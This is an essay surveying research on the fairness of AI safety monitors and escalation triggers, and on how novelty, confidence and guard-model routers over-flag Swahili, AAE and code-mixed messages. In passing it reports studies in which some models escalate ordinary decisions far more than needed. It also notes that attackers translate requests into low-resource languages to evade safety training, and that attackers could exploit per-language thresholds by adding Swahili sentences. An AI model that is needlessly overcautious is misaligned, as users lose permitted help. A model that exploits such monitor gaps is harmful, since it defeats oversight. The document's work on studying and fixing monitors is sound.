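*Fair Outlier Detection* (Deepak P and Abraham, 2020) quotes the statistician Douglas Hawkins's classic definition of outliers, which "deviate so much from other observations as to arouse suspicion" that a different process produced them. A thermometer reading of 400 degrees in a kitchen, for example, makes an engineer suspect a broken sensor. When the data come from people, the different process may just be a different upbringing. A detector that picks out a Swahili message among English ones is right that its origin is different, but it is a mistake to treat that difference as a sign of wrongdoing.

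Any method for finding unusual people needs a model of usual ones, and the majority dominates that model. Deepak P and Abraham give the example of a dataset that is 75% men and 25% women, with a distance measure that tends to place people of the same sex close together. If a man and a woman are equally odd by human judgement, the woman gets the higher outlier score because her nearest neighbours are further away. Most of the man's nearest neighbours are other men, who lie close to him, but the woman has fewer women nearby, so her nearest neighbours include more men.

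Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021), in *FAIROD*, describe this as confusing statistical minorities (rare data points) with societal minorities (such as ethnic groups). In their simulation, as they shrank one group relative to the other, its outlier scores rose and the detector flagged its members more often.

A group's false alarm rate can depend on how varied its members are as well as on its size. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) examines detectors that learn to compress photographs of faces and treat the ones that compress badly as outliers. According to the paper, many of the outliers were African Americans, who made up less than 15% of the photographs, so the model had used its limited capacity on features of larger groups. Several groups that were over-represented among the outliers also wore many styles of hat, which had nothing to do with the task. Slang and informal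 spelling may have the same effect in text.

Small groups don't always get more false alarms, though. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same share of true outliers, then removed up to 80% of one group. An isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that quickly end up alone as outliers, raised more false alarms about the shrunken group. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are, flagged that group less often, because its ordinary members were now thinly spread too and its true outliers were harder to tell apart from them. Ding and colleagues conclude that developers can't blame biased data alone, since the choice of algorithm determines which group is affected by the errors. A language missing entirely from the training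 data would probably raise many false alarms under either method.

### A million harmless messages

Suppose an assistant receives a million harmless messages, 2% of them in Swahili and the rest in English. In the MOOD experiment, Feng and colleagues set each monitor to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations, which here means 9,800 of the 980,000 English messages. Applying their Swahili rates to the other 20,000 gives:

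| Monitor | English messages flagged | Swahili messages flagged | Swahili share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 9,800 | 0 | 0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 9,800 | 2,180 | 18% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 9,800 | 19,680 | 67% |
| The same, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 9,800 | 1,520 | 13% |

With the Mahalanobis monitor, the 2% of messages in Swahili cause about 67% of the false alarms. Adding 20 Swahili examples cuts their share to about 13%, but the monitor still flags Swahili speakers 7.6 times as often as English speakers. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would miss this gap, because the repaired monitor flags 1.1% of all messages, close to the 1% target.

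The false alarms about Swahili can also make the system worse at monitoring English. Suppose staff can review only 10,000 of the Mahalanobis monitor's 29,480 flags and pick them at random. They will see about a third of the 9,800 flagged English messages, but could have reviewed them all if there were no other flags. Shekhar and colleagues make the same point about policing, where if capacity is limited, checking a minority too often means checking the majority too little.

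They also warn of a feedback loop, in which the results of these checks become training data. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful in each language, and the monitor flags half of the harmful English messages and all of the harmful Swahili ones. Even if reviewers judge every flag correctly, they will confirm twice as many harmful messages per thousand in Swahili as in English. A developer who used those results as training data could train the next monitor to treat Swahili messages as twice as likely to be harmful.

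### Triggers based on confidence

Some triggers escalate the messages that the fast model is unsure about. This is a form of selective classification, in which a model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. Abstaining usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found that it can widen the accuracy gaps between groups (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020).

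Jones's team used five datasets in which models pick up a misleading cue. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to rely on the tube and miss the fluid in untreated patients. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the misleading cue was negation words. When the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst-served group, but from 77% to 95% on the next-worst group. On photographs of faces, accuracy on the worst-served group fell, because the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong about them.

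A dialect could be a misleading cue of this kind. A toxicity classifier that has learned to associate AAE with abuse may be confidently wrong about a harmless tweet, so a confidence-based trigger wouldn't send it for a second look, and the speaker would be harmed by too little escalation. Jones's groups weren't dialects and the models are old, so we don't know how often this happens. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that abstaining on low confidence has a disparate impact on small subgroups, which evaluations of broad groups can miss. For instance, a test that treats all Swahili writers as one group might miss the effect on those who write in Sheng.

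Abstention can also be a disadvantage in itself. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) considers a lender whose model withholds uncertain predictions and leaves those cases to a loan officer. Applicants from groups with sparse credit histories get more uncertain predictions, so they wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. Two people who are equally likely to repay can therefore go through different procedures because the model has less data on one person's group.

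### Equal flag rates and equal false positive rates

A fairness rule for these systems could require them to flag the same share of each group's messages (equal flag rates, also called statistical parity) or the same share of each group's *harmless* messages (equal false positive rates). Every message in the example above is harmless, so the two rules are equivalent there, and the Mahalanobis monitor breaks both.

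The rules conflict when harmful messages are more common in one group. A group's flag rate is

flag rate = *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

where *b* is the share of the group's messages that are harmful (the base rate), *t* is the share of harmful messages that the system flags, and *f* is the false positive rate. Suppose the system catches 80% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones in both languages, but 1% of English messages are harmful and 3% of Swahili ones are. Its flag rate is then 1.79% for English and 3.37% for Swahili, although it makes errors at the same rates in both. To bring the Swahili flag rate down to 1.79%, it would have to let through at least 40% of the harmful Swahili messages, even if it stopped raising false alarms altogether.

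Neither rule is enough by itself. A system can achieve equal flag rates by flagging 1% of each group at random, which Shekhar and colleagues call "laziness". It can keep false positives low for Swahili speakers by not monitoring Swahili, but that would leave those speakers unprotected. Shekhar and colleagues therefore also want the system to catch the same share of true cases in every group.

Long's *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equality of false positive rates doesn't track fairness at all. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) examines eleven statistical criteria and rejects ten as requirements of fairness, because a perfectly fair algorithm can violate them.

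An example with coins, in the spirit of Hedden's argument, shows how. Everyone in two rooms holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever the label is above 50%. In the first room, half the coins are labelled 90% and half 10%. In the second, half are labelled 60% and half 40%. Half the coins in each room should land heads. But of the coins that land tails, the algorithm will have wrongly predicted heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, because the second room's coins are harder to predict. Nobody in the second room has been wronged, since the algorithm used the best possible evidence in the same way for everyone.

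The Swahili speakers' situation is different, because the monitor's score isn't good evidence about them. Calibration, the criterion Hedden doesn't reject, requires a given risk score to correspond to the same actual risk in every group. The Mahalanobis monitor scores 98.4% of harmless Swahili messages above a threshold that only 1% of harmless English messages exceed. If harmful messages are equally common in both languages, its score almost certainly overstates the risk of Swahili messages. The monitor therefore probably fails the calibration test that critics of equal false positive rates accept, so their objection doesn't justify using it.

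Hedden also allows that unequal error rates can be some evidence of unfairness, and distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of the decisions people base on it. Escalation is a decision, so a developer could act unfairly even with a well-calibrated score.

The philosophers Lazar and Stone set a standard that is easier to apply here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Adding 20 Swahili examples removed most of the false alarms and left average detection unchanged, so by this standard a developer who knew this and did nothing would be acting unfairly.

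### The moral argument

Unfairness based on speech is much older than language models. The linguist John Baugh used the term "linguistic profiling" for guessing people's race from their voices and treating them accordingly. In experiments in the 1990s, he phoned landlords in different accents and got fewer appointments in mostly white areas when he used African American English or Chicano English. Language models can show similar prejudice. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (Koul, 2026) cites a 2024 *Nature* article by Hofmann and colleagues on covertly racist decisions that language models make about people based on their dialect.

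A novelty detector doesn't need to guess anyone's race to produce a similar pattern. The argument that the result is unfair goes:

1. Escalation is a burden.
2. The trigger puts more of this burden on some people because of how they write.
3. How they write is no evidence that they mean harm.
4. It is unfair to burden some people more than others because of a trait that gives no reason for doing so.
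5. So the trigger treats these people unfairly.

The Swahili test supports the second premise unusually well. Its conversations were translations of ordinary ones, so the difference in flag rates must come from the language or the translation.

The fourth premise has a basis in luck egalitarianism, the view that people shouldn't be worse off through bad luck they did nothing to cause. Deepak P and Abraham use it to defend equal flag rates, as do Shekhar and colleagues, since nobody chooses their race or sex. People don't choose their first language either, and many couldn't switch to another. An opponent could reply that the brother speaks English and chose to mix in Hindi, but having to write more formally than he normally would is still a burden that his sister doesn't bear. The reply works better against someone who writes in a cipher, because nobody has a cipher as a first language.

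### Whether escalation is a burden

A user may benefit from a flag that sends their message to a better model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Small models answered multiple-choice questions and passed the half they were least sure about to larger ones. On a reading test, the larger models were 26 to 33 percentage points more accurate, so escalation was usually an advantage.

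On average, 53% of the Bangla questions went to the larger model, compared with 44% of the English ones. When Hossen's team sent the same share of questions in every language to the larger model, accuracy rose by 1.35 points in English and fell by 0.26 to 0.56 points in the other languages. Unequal escalation had therefore put English speakers at a slight disadvantage, though their answers were still the most accurate overall. The pattern varied across models and tests. With one family of models, the gap between the most and least escalated languages reached 30 points, and in three of the nine combinations of model and test, Bangla questions went to the larger model least often.

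With other triggers, dialect speakers don't get this advantage. Koul studied routers that estimate a question's difficulty from its length and send short questions to weaker models. AAE can leave out words that standard English requires, as in "when X air" for "when did X air", so the same question can be rated as easier. Of 279 questions, 68 went to a weaker model in AAE than in standard English, and 42 went to a stronger one. For Indian English, the figures were 101 and 34. A rule-based program had produced the AAE and Indian English versions, but the pattern was the same for 37,704 sentences written by English learners. The router sent 1,272 of the original sentences to a weaker model than their corrected versions and 474 to a stronger one.

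Koul found no significant loss of accuracy from these routing decisions. Dialect speakers may still have good reason to want the stronger model. A model with 8 billion parameters answered 32% of the AAE questions correctly, and Claude Opus answered 52% correctly. But Claude got 60% right in standard English, while the smaller model did about equally well in both varieties. Escalation would therefore give AAE speakers more correct answers but leave them further behind speakers of standard English.

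Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, suggest that a designer could deliberately send more cases from disadvantaged groups to human reviewers. They warn that this assumes the reviewers are accurate and fair, which is a large assumption. Sargeant and colleagues cite research finding that most lenders who overruled a model's predictions did no better than chance or systematically favoured groups that were already advantaged.

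The first premise is therefore too broad. Escalation is a burden when it brings delay, suspicion or refusal without a better answer, as it probably would for the brother's question about rice. When escalation helps, the gap in escalation rates still needs a justification, because the people who get less of it can complain. A model's poor grasp of a language can justify a gap, but only in how much care the model takes to work out what a message means.

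### Whether unusual language is evidence of misuse

The third premise is the most vulnerable. Attackers do use ciphers, odd formatting and rare languages to get past safety training. Chatbots in the TukaBench tests refused harmful prompts less often in African languages than in English, so an attacker has a reason to translate a request into Hausa.

Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging individuals by the average of their group, as when an insurer charges all young men more because young men crash more often. People disagree about when this is fair, but any defense of it requires a real difference between the groups. If Swahili messages are no more likely to be harmful than English ones, that defense doesn't apply to a monitor that flags them more often.

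How much a language raises the chance of misuse depends on how much more common it is among attackers than among ordinary users:

odds of misuse given the language = overall odds of misuse × (share of attackers' messages in it ÷ share of ordinary messages in it)

If 100 harmful messages are added to the million harmless ones, and attackers use languages in the same proportions as everyone else, two of the 100 will be in Swahili and the language will be no evidence of harm. But if ten are in Swahili, the language is five times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones. The chance that a Swahili message is harmful is then about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 10,900 for an English one. So language is evidence, and the third premise is false as it stands, although 99.95% of Swahili messages are still harmless.

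Such a difference seldom justifies flagging messages for their language alone. If preventing one misuse is worth less than about 2,000 false alarms, the developer should not flag every message in either language. If it is worth more than about 10,900, the same reasoning supports flagging every message in both. The reasoning favours flagging all the Swahili messages and none of the English ones only between those values. Airports face a similar choice, and they scan everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites this example, from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, to show that fairness sometimes means treating people alike despite such differences.

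Language could reasonably change the decision on a message that is already suspicious. If the content alone suggests a 1 in 100 chance of misuse, evidence that multiplies the odds by five raises it to about 1 in 21. Ding and colleagues argue that it can be appropriate to penalise groups at different rates when there is evidence that their base rates differ. Deepak P and Abraham reject this even where the difference is real, and want the inconvenience shared in proportion to each group's size. A middle position seems best, in which a developer that has measured a difference in risk may give language a small weight that matches the measurement, though a fivefold difference in risk is far too small to justify a 98-fold difference in false alarms.

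None of these studies measured how much misuse occurs in each language, though developers could estimate it from their own logs. They would have to check a random sample of messages in each language, because counting only flagged messages would bring back the feedback loop.

If attackers prefer Hausa because the model's safety training is weaker in Hausa, the extra risk comes largely from the developer's neglect, but flagging Hausa puts the burden on its speakers. The defence may also stop working, because attackers can switch languages as soon as they notice the flags, while most ordinary speakers will keep writing in Hausa.

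### Whether it matters that nobody meant any harm

Baugh's landlords chose whom to invite, whereas the designers of a novelty detector presumably have nothing against Swahili speakers. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) points out that if difficult queries are often in under-represented languages or non-standard styles, a system that minimises costs can give some groups worse service without anyone intending it.

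The argument above doesn't depend on intentions, so a lack of bad intent doesn't refute it. That lack does affect how much blame the designers deserve, and perhaps what kind of wrong has occurred. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, has two main forms. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) describes testimonial injustice as "the unjust deflation of a speaker's credibility due to identity prejudice". Hermeneutical injustice comes from gaps in a society's shared concepts that make some people's experiences hard to understand.

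*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) counts it as testimonial injustice when a model gives lower scores to sentences that reflect a group's way of speaking. This stretches the idea, because a Mahalanobis distance contains no prejudice about who is believable, and the brother is asking a question, not giving testimony. The term fits better at the next stage, if the flag leads a reviewer or a stricter model to discount his explanation that he just wants to know about rice.

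Hermeneutical injustice doesn't fit exactly either, because millions of people understand his question. The closest match may be what *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) calls access injustice, in which speakers of neglected languages get worse information because developers gave their languages low priority, which developers can do without any hostility.

A related problem affects text *about* marginalised groups, whatever language it is in. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for training data and three guardrails for deployed models, and found that both disproportionately flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. As with AAE, filtering such text out of the training data could make it look more unusual to a later detector.

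Carelessness can be unfair even without ill will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is evidence of unequal care. A developer who sets a threshold using English conversations and never checks another language has taken care over false alarms only for English speakers. Feng's team did check other languages, and published both the problem and a fix.

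The law in some countries also covers unintended discrimination. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold is a rule of this kind, and that diverting people into slower and less consistent review can count as a disadvantage. They doubt that using such a threshold would be *direct* discrimination, for which good motives are no defence, because uncertainty is too loosely tied to any one characteristic.

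Their case studies are lending and criminal justice, so it is untested how far the argument applies to chatbots. Language isn't a protected characteristic in itself, so a Swahili speaker would have to show a disadvantage linked to race, which in UK law includes ethnic and national origins. The developer could reply that catching dangerous AI behaviour is a legitimate aim, which it surely is. But a court would also ask whether a less discriminatory method was available, and a developer that flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili would have to explain why it hadn't added 20 examples.

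## Ways to make the trigger respond to moral content

Adding 20 Swahili examples stopped one detector from reacting to Swahili. Developers have several other ways to make a trigger less sensitive to wording. Most reduce false alarms about ordinary requests, but few help with the opposite failure, in which a hard question in plain English gets a fast answer.

### Scoring a translation

The most direct remedy is to automate the translation test. When a message scores above the threshold, the system translates it into plain English and scores the translation. Suppose the threshold is 100, and the brother's question about rice scores 180 but its translation scores 60. Most of the score came from the wording, so the question can go back to the fast component. If the translation had scored 170, the subject would be unfamiliar and the message would stay on the slow path. This method needs a translator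 that handles the dialect well. Likelihood ratios, which also try to remove the background, need a second model that is as bad at the dialect as the first.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one of the few studies to measure escalation directly, tested how a confidence-based trigger handles translated requests. Three commercial systems picked the user's intent from a list for 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. A request counted as passed to a person if the system gave its top choice a probability below 0.9. One system gave the right intent a probability of 0.98 for "hey siri what's the time", 0.52 for the Swahili version and 0.30 for the Javanese one. It picked the right intent in all three cases but would have answered only the English request automatically.

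Among requests that a system got right in both English and another language, it handled the English version automatically 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often. Translating the requests into English first cut this gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. For requests that native speakers had written in five African languages, machine translation cut the share passed to a person from 40% to 22% in one system, 57% to 19% in another and 34% to 15% in the third. Accuracy also rose, so translation helped the systems understand the requests.

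Results for harder questions are less encouraging. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave open models exam questions in 16 African languages. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English, but only 60% of the time in the African languages. Measured against English questions of equal difficulty, the gap shrank by about a quarter when the African-language questions were translated into English.

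A bad translation can also make a harmless message seem dangerous or hide a real danger. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were to handle safely in another language, but that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases. Even a good translation can lose the signs of friendship in a birthday message or the wording that disguises the purpose of a question about locks, so the system should keep the original and check what the translation changed.

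Translation can also undo correct escalations. The mixed Hindi and English question about a chatbot made from a dead father's messages is hard and should be escalated, but the original trigger scores it high because of its wording, not its moral content. The plain English version scores low, so with the repaired trigger the system would send the question to the fast component.

### Separate thresholds for each language

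A developer could keep the original score and set a different threshold for each language, so that the system flags 1% of harmless messages in both Swahili and English. The developer would need enough harmless examples in each language to set its threshold.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't improve the score. If difficult Swahili messages have the same distribution of scores as harmless ones, a threshold that lets through 99% of the harmless messages will also let through 99% of the difficult ones.

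Yao and colleagues found a similar limit for confidence. They chose a threshold for each language that kept errors to 5% of the requests handled automatically, then tried it on new requests. One system could handle 57.8% of English requests this way, but only 40.5% on average in the other languages. Across the three systems, the gap was 17.3 to 18.9 points. About half of the thresholds exceeded the 5% error limit on the new requests.

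Grimbly tried recalibrating confidence separately for each language, so that answers given with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. This cut the average calibration error in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. However, the models could still answer only about 7.5% of the questions without exceeding their English error rate. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, they could have answered about 51%. Recalibration changes the confidence scores but not the order of the answers, so wrong answers that ranked above right ones stay there. It is unclear whether the models judge their own answers worse in these languages or simply find the questions harder.

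The system also has to identify the language before it can pick a threshold. Half the words in the brother's question are English, so a language detector could assign it to either language. Dialects are even harder to identify. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) combined a general toxicity classifier with a model that predicted whether a tweet was in AAE. Some of its errors occurred because the dialect model mislabelled tweets as AAE when the general classifier had classified them correctly. Guessing that someone writes AAE also comes uncomfortably close to guessing their race, which is how Baugh's landlords discriminated.

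Attackers can also exploit separate thresholds. If the system tolerates higher scores in Swahili, someone with a strange English prompt can add a few Swahili sentences to get the higher threshold.

### Broader training data

Developers can also train the detector or guard model on harmless text in more language varieties. Yao and colleagues tested a small classifier trained on requests in all 51 languages. It handled English requests automatically only 1.8 percentage points more often than requests in the average other language, but it made more errors than the commercial systems.

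Few languages have enough labelled safety data, so developers often translate it from English. *CREST* (2025) used several translation models to do this for a wide range of languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) adapted examples to other cultures and translated them, then translated them back into English and kept only those whose safety label was unchanged. That check can catch a translation that turns a harmless question into a threat. But it doesn't test whether the phrasing is natural, so stilted Swahili passes if its translation back into English gets the right label.

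Broader data helps only with the varieties that someone thought to include. A trigger whose data includes formal Swahili may still flag Sheng, and one whose data includes Hindi may still flag Hindi mixed with English. Collecting harmless messages from real users would cover more of these varieties, but the developer would need the users' consent and speakers who could check the messages.

The labels need checking too, because adding more African American English (AAE) to the training data with biased labels could strengthen the association between the dialect and abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect.

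In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues used translation to correct toxicity labels on tweets in African American English. They had GPT-3 translate the tweets labelled toxic into the English typical of white Americans. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50.

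A classifier trained on the corrected labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, down from 16.8% with the original labels. The best method that left the labels alone, which trained only on examples that were hard for the model, reached 13.7%. The test labels may themselves be biased, so all these rates are uncertain. Zhou and colleagues warned against using their relabeling method in real products, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and could introduce toxic language.

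### Predicting whether slower judgement would change the verdict

Instead of defining "unfamiliar," a developer can train a router, a small model that predicts whether the slow path would correct the fast one. Rare wording would then justify switching to the slow path only if it led to mistakes that the slow path could fix.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, built a router for two guard models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They ran both on labelled examples and gave each example a routing label:

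- 1 if the small guard was wrong and the large one was right
- 0 in every other case

The router learned to predict this label from the small guard's internal representation of the text. The researchers also trained it on paraphrases, because examples labelled 1 were rare. The results, averaged over six safety tests, were:

| Setup | Inputs sent to the large guard | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 0% | 0.672 |
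| SafeRoute | 19.7% | 0.755 |
| Large guard alone | 100% | 0.750 |

The router matched the large guard's accuracy while using it for about a fifth of the inputs, but it still escalated more than necessary. On one of the six tests, a perfect router would have scored 0.815 while using the large guard for only 5.27% of inputs.

SafeRoute also reduced false alarms caused by dangerous-sounding words. Judging from the published XSTest scores, the small guard wrongly flagged 11 of 368 harmless conversations, and SafeRoute about 3.

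But if both guards mistake a harmless AAE message for abuse, the routing label is 0, so the router learns to leave the small guard's mistake in place. A third judge who knows the dialect would have to correct it.

In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small guard models to check a message against a list of written policies. For each policy, a single model predicts whether the judgement is easy or hard and then makes it, writing out its reasoning only if it predicted "hard". The training examples were labelled for difficulty according to how often three other models agreed on the verdict.

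In the last stage of training, the researchers compared each verdict that followed reasoning with a quick verdict on the same message and policy. They then rewarded the model according to whether the reasoning had helped:

| Quick verdict | Verdict after reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0 if labelled hard, +0.8 if labelled easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
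| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

(A separate score for the quality of the reasoning could adjust these amounts.)

Without these comparisons, the model learned to reason about nearly everything. With them, the version built on Google's Gemma reasoned about 31.8% of policies and had an F1 score of 0.801 on policies it hadn't seen in training. A version built on Nvidia's Nemotron reasoned about 36.3% and scored 0.645. Near the end of training, when the Gemma version reasoned, it corrected a wrong verdict about 23% of the time and made a right one wrong about 17% of the time. In the remaining 60% or so of cases, reasoning didn't change whether the verdict was right.

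AdaGuard's difficulty labels could bring the dialect problem back. If the three models understand Nigerian Pidgin poorly and disagree about a harmless message, the message gets the label "hard". AdaGuard then loses 1.5 points on a separate part of its reward if it predicts "easy" and skips the reasoning, even if its verdict is right. It could therefore learn to treat Pidgin itself as difficult.

Lee and colleagues report no tests on dialects or low-resource languages, and Kazemi Rad and colleagues report none in their main results. Even good average results could hide many errors in a language that few users write in.

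Both systems also judge whether a message breaks a safety rule, not whether it is morally difficult. The question about the dead father breaks no obvious rule, so both of SafeRoute's guards would probably call it safe and the router would not escalate it. A router for moral questions would need examples in which careful judges disagreed with the fast answer, and collecting those would be slow and expensive.

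### Uncertainty and moral conflict

Some triggers use the model's own doubt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed that models already use confidence to decide whether to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions and let it decline to answer. The model's confidence predicted its choices about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or features of its wording and topic. In Gemma 3 27B, they directly altered the internal signals associated with confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered confidence the most and 7.0% when they raised it the most.

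That is strong evidence that confidence affects behaviour, but confidence can still vary with language. The Swahili speaker who asked Siri for the time got a less confident answer to the same easy question. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt and also found less consistent safety behaviour in low-resource languages. A trigger based on disagreement between answers could therefore escalate prompts in those languages more often.

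Asking the model how sure it is may not help. In the MOOD tests, a monitor that used stated uncertainty flagged only 1.1% of harmless Swahili, but in Grimbly's tests, stated confidence for the African languages separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance (AUROC 0.54).

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested escalation on moral dilemmas. A model had to predict a human decision, then choose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. If escalation always costs the same and correct actions cost nothing, the cheapest policy is to escalate when

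chance of being right < 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as escalating, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Six models escalated between 68% and 100% of them. This shows that the models escalate most difficult cases (sensitivity), but not that they leave ordinary cases alone (selectivity), since a model that escalated everything would score 100%.

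DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested models on ordinary tasks, such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and estimated how accurate each model's predictions would have to be for it to escalate only half the time. The estimate was 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. It was above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which implies that they would escalate more than half of ordinary decisions even if their predictions were always right.

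The high escalation rates on dilemmas may have little to do with morality. The models predicted people's choices correctly only 40% to 71% of the time, so the 75% rule would escalate all the dilemmas, along with any hotel booking that was equally hard to predict. Only Qwen3.5-9B provides slight evidence that something besides low accuracy led to escalation. It escalated 68% of the dilemmas even though its 61% accuracy on them was above its threshold of about 55% on ordinary tasks. But this is one small model, and the dilemmas differ from hotel bookings in many ways besides moral content.

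A more direct trigger would look for conflict between moral considerations. After restating a request in plain words, the model could rate the strongest reason for giving the requested help and the strongest reason against it, each from 0 to 10, and take

conflict = the smaller of the two ratings

The rice question might get 9 for and 0 against, so its conflict score is 0. The question about the dead father might get 6 for, because the chatbot could comfort his children, and 5 against, because he never agreed to it and it could make their grief harder, so its score is 5. A question with a trivial reason on each side would score 1. The scores shouldn't depend on whether the person wrote in English or a mix of Hindi and English, as long as the model understood both.

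None of these studies tested such a trigger, and it could easily fail. A model that must look for reasons against helping may invent some, such as the risk of food poisoning from old rice. It may also miss the conflict in a new kind of case, because it learned what matters from older ones. A plainly malicious request could score 0 because there is a strong reason against helping and none for it, so the system would still need a separate safety check.

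### A test that crosses wording with moral content

A fair test of any of these triggers must vary wording and moral content separately. Researchers could collect 400 ordinary requests and 400 morally difficult ones, using judges who understand them fully, and leave out any whose difficulty the judges dispute. Native speakers would then write each request in both a familiar and an unfamiliar form, and other speakers would check that the two mean the same. The researchers would run all 1,600 messages through the trigger and report four escalation rates. These invented results show a trigger that passes and one that fails:

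| Wording | Moral content | Trigger that passes | Trigger that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Ordinary | 2% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar | Ordinary | 3% | 58% |
| Familiar | Difficult | 80% | 6% |
| Unfamiliar | Difficult | 78% | 61% |

With the trigger that passes, difficult content raises the escalation rate by 78 points in familiar wording and 75 in unfamiliar wording, while changing the wording shifts the rate by only one or two points. With the trigger that fails, unfamiliar wording raises the rate by 56 points for ordinary requests and 55 for difficult ones, while difficult content adds only three or four.

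All four rates are necessary. Comparing only difficult requests in unfamiliar wording with ordinary ones in familiar wording would give 61% against 2%, and a reader might conclude that the failing trigger detects moral difficulty very well. Testing only difficult requests would favour a trigger that escalates everything, and testing only ordinary ones would favour a trigger that escalates nothing.

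Researchers should report the four rates for each language and dialect, and count requests to clarify a message's meaning separately from other escalations. They should include at least one language or dialect that developers did not use to train the trigger or set its thresholds, to show how the trigger treats people whose way of writing the developers did not anticipate.
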